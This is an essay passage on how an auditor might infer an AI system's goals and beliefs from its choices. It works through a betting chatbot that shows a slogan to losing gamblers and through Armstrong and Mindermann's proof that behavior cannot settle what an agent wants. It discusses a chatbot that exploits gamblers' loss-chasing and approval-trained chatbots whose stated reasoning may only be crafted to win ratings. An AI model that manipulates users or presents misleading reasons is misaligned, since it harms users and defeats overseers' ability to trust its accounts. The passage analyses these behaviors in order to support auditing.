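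A system might also need only a behavioral rule. If it has the rule that people say things are where they last saw them, it can work out whom to send out of the room before moving the coffee machine. Slater and colleagues don't rule out such shortcuts. They suspect that models rely on wording more than people do, because the models' scores varied more between settings such as a hospital and a hotel. GPT-5's scores typically varied by about five percentage points and people's by one. But with 120 goals per setting, chance could account for up to about four points of GPT-5's variation, so this is weak evidence.

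### Beliefs and goals fit behavior only together

So far we have assumed that we know the system's goal. If we don't, showing A to losing customers is consistent with a system that aims to make money and knows that people chase their losses, but also with one that aims to please customers and believes they enjoy the chase.

The ambiguity is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a system cares only about whether a customer bets again. Let u be the value it places on this, positive if it wants the customer to bet and negative if it wants the customer to stop. Let p_A and p_B be the chances it gives to another bet after each offer. It prefers A when:

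(p_A − p_B) × u > 0

If the site wants customers to bet (u = 1) and believes that the chances of a bet are 70% after A and 50% after B, the result is 0.2, so it shows A. If it wants them to stop (u = −1) and believes that the chances are 50% after A and 70% after B, the result is also 0.2, and it shows A again. The same choice therefore fits a site that exploits gamblers competently and one that tries to help them but is badly misinformed. The method for recovering probabilities from a system's choices works only because the auditor sets the system's goal.

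Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They were concerned with the reverse problem, in which an AI tries to infer what *people* want from how they act, but the mathematics also applies to a policy. They divide whatever produces behavior into two parts:

- a *reward function*, R, which says how much the agent values each action in each situation
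- a *planner*, p, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs

A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. This planner fits π when paired with any R, so behavior alone can't rule out any goal. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation would not help.

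### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The natural response is to choose the simplest pair, as we choose the shortest description of a log. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails too. All of these pairs fit the betting policy:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Larger stakes are better | Picks the offer that best serves the goal |
| Smaller stakes are better | Picks the offer that *worst* serves the goal |
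| Nothing matters | Shows A after losses and B otherwise, regardless of the goal |
| Doing exactly what the policy does is good | Picks whatever is most rewarding right now |

Reversing both the desire for larger stakes and the belief paired with it gives the pair with a desire for smaller stakes. A program can do this with two minus signs, so the two descriptions are almost equally long. The same is true of the site's language model. Describing it as wanting larger stakes and believing that people try to win back their losses saved thousands of bits compared with the raw log, but the reversed description would save nearly as many.

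The pairs in the last two rows are *degenerate*, meaning that they contain no real information about what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that they are always among the simplest:

1. Take the shortest description of any pair that fits the policy.
2. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do this is short.
3. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by building a planner that always produces it.
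4. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair.

This requires a programming language in which these instructions are short. Someone could design a language that gives the correct pair a one-character name, but we would have no reason to use that language unless we already knew the answer.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person with a pair, a reward function and a planner that turns it into behavior. It argues, but doesn't prove, that the pair we would consider correct for a human is much longer than the degenerate pairs that fit the same behavior, because it has to specify each of the person's biases exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account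 of what someone wants has to say how much of a price is preference and how much is this bias. People from different cultures also disagree about which behavior is rational, so this account contains information that isn't in the behavior.

The betting policy is much simpler than a person, and the pair in which nothing matters is arguably the right description of it, since it would show A after losses whatever anyone wanted. The problem is more serious for a system whose behavior we can't predict without ascribing some goal to it.

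Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. People must share some of these, because they often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. One example is Dennett's rule that a system believes the truths its experience has made available. This rule excludes the pair in which the system wants smaller stakes, because stakes rose after A throughout training and a system that wanted them to fall should have noticed this.

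That assumption doesn't settle whether the chatbot wants money or wants to please customers, because customers may really enjoy the slogan. To test this, the judge can have the site give the chatbot convincing evidence that losing customers hate slogan A but still stake more after seeing it. The chatbot should keep showing A if it wants money and stop if it wants to please customers. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to this experiment, because a planner can include any reaction to evidence, such as ignoring it. So the judge has to assume that the chatbot understood the evidence and took it seriously.

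### How far knowing the reward helps

Someone judging an AI system has an advantage over someone observing a person or a chimpanzee, because the engineers can say what reward they used. The betting policy was rewarded for the money staked, which is evidence against the idea that it wants to console people but doesn't rule it out. The reward determined which behavior training reinforced, but the policy need not have adopted it as a goal. Two systems that made the same choices in training would have earned the same reward, even if they wanted different things.

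Knowing the reward therefore helps most if training included situations in which the possible goals lead to different choices. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's training visits were by losing customers who said they disliked slogan A but staked $10 more when they saw it. A chatbot that wanted to please would show them B and take in an average of 50 cents less per visit, or $500 less over 1,000 visits. If individual stakes have a standard deviation of $40, the total over 1,000 visits has a standard deviation of about $1,265, so training could easily fail to eliminate this behavior. Over 100,000 visits the loss would be $50,000, about four times the standard deviation, and training would probably eliminate it. A judge who asks the engineers what the reward was should also ask what mix of customers the chatbot was trained on.

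The problem arises in practice with the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval. The chatbots' written reasoning appeals to the user's well-being, which fits a system that wants to help but has false beliefs about what helps. It also fits a system that wants approval and has learned to produce acceptable reasons. Both systems would have received the same ratings.

If the judge assumes that the system pursues its training reward, the system's choices become evidence about its beliefs. But the assumption doesn't help the judge decide whether the system knows a habit or a fact about minds, because either kind of knowledge would have raised ordinary customers' stakes equally well. To find out, the judge still needs customers like the one whose bets lost overnight and who hasn't yet looked at the results.
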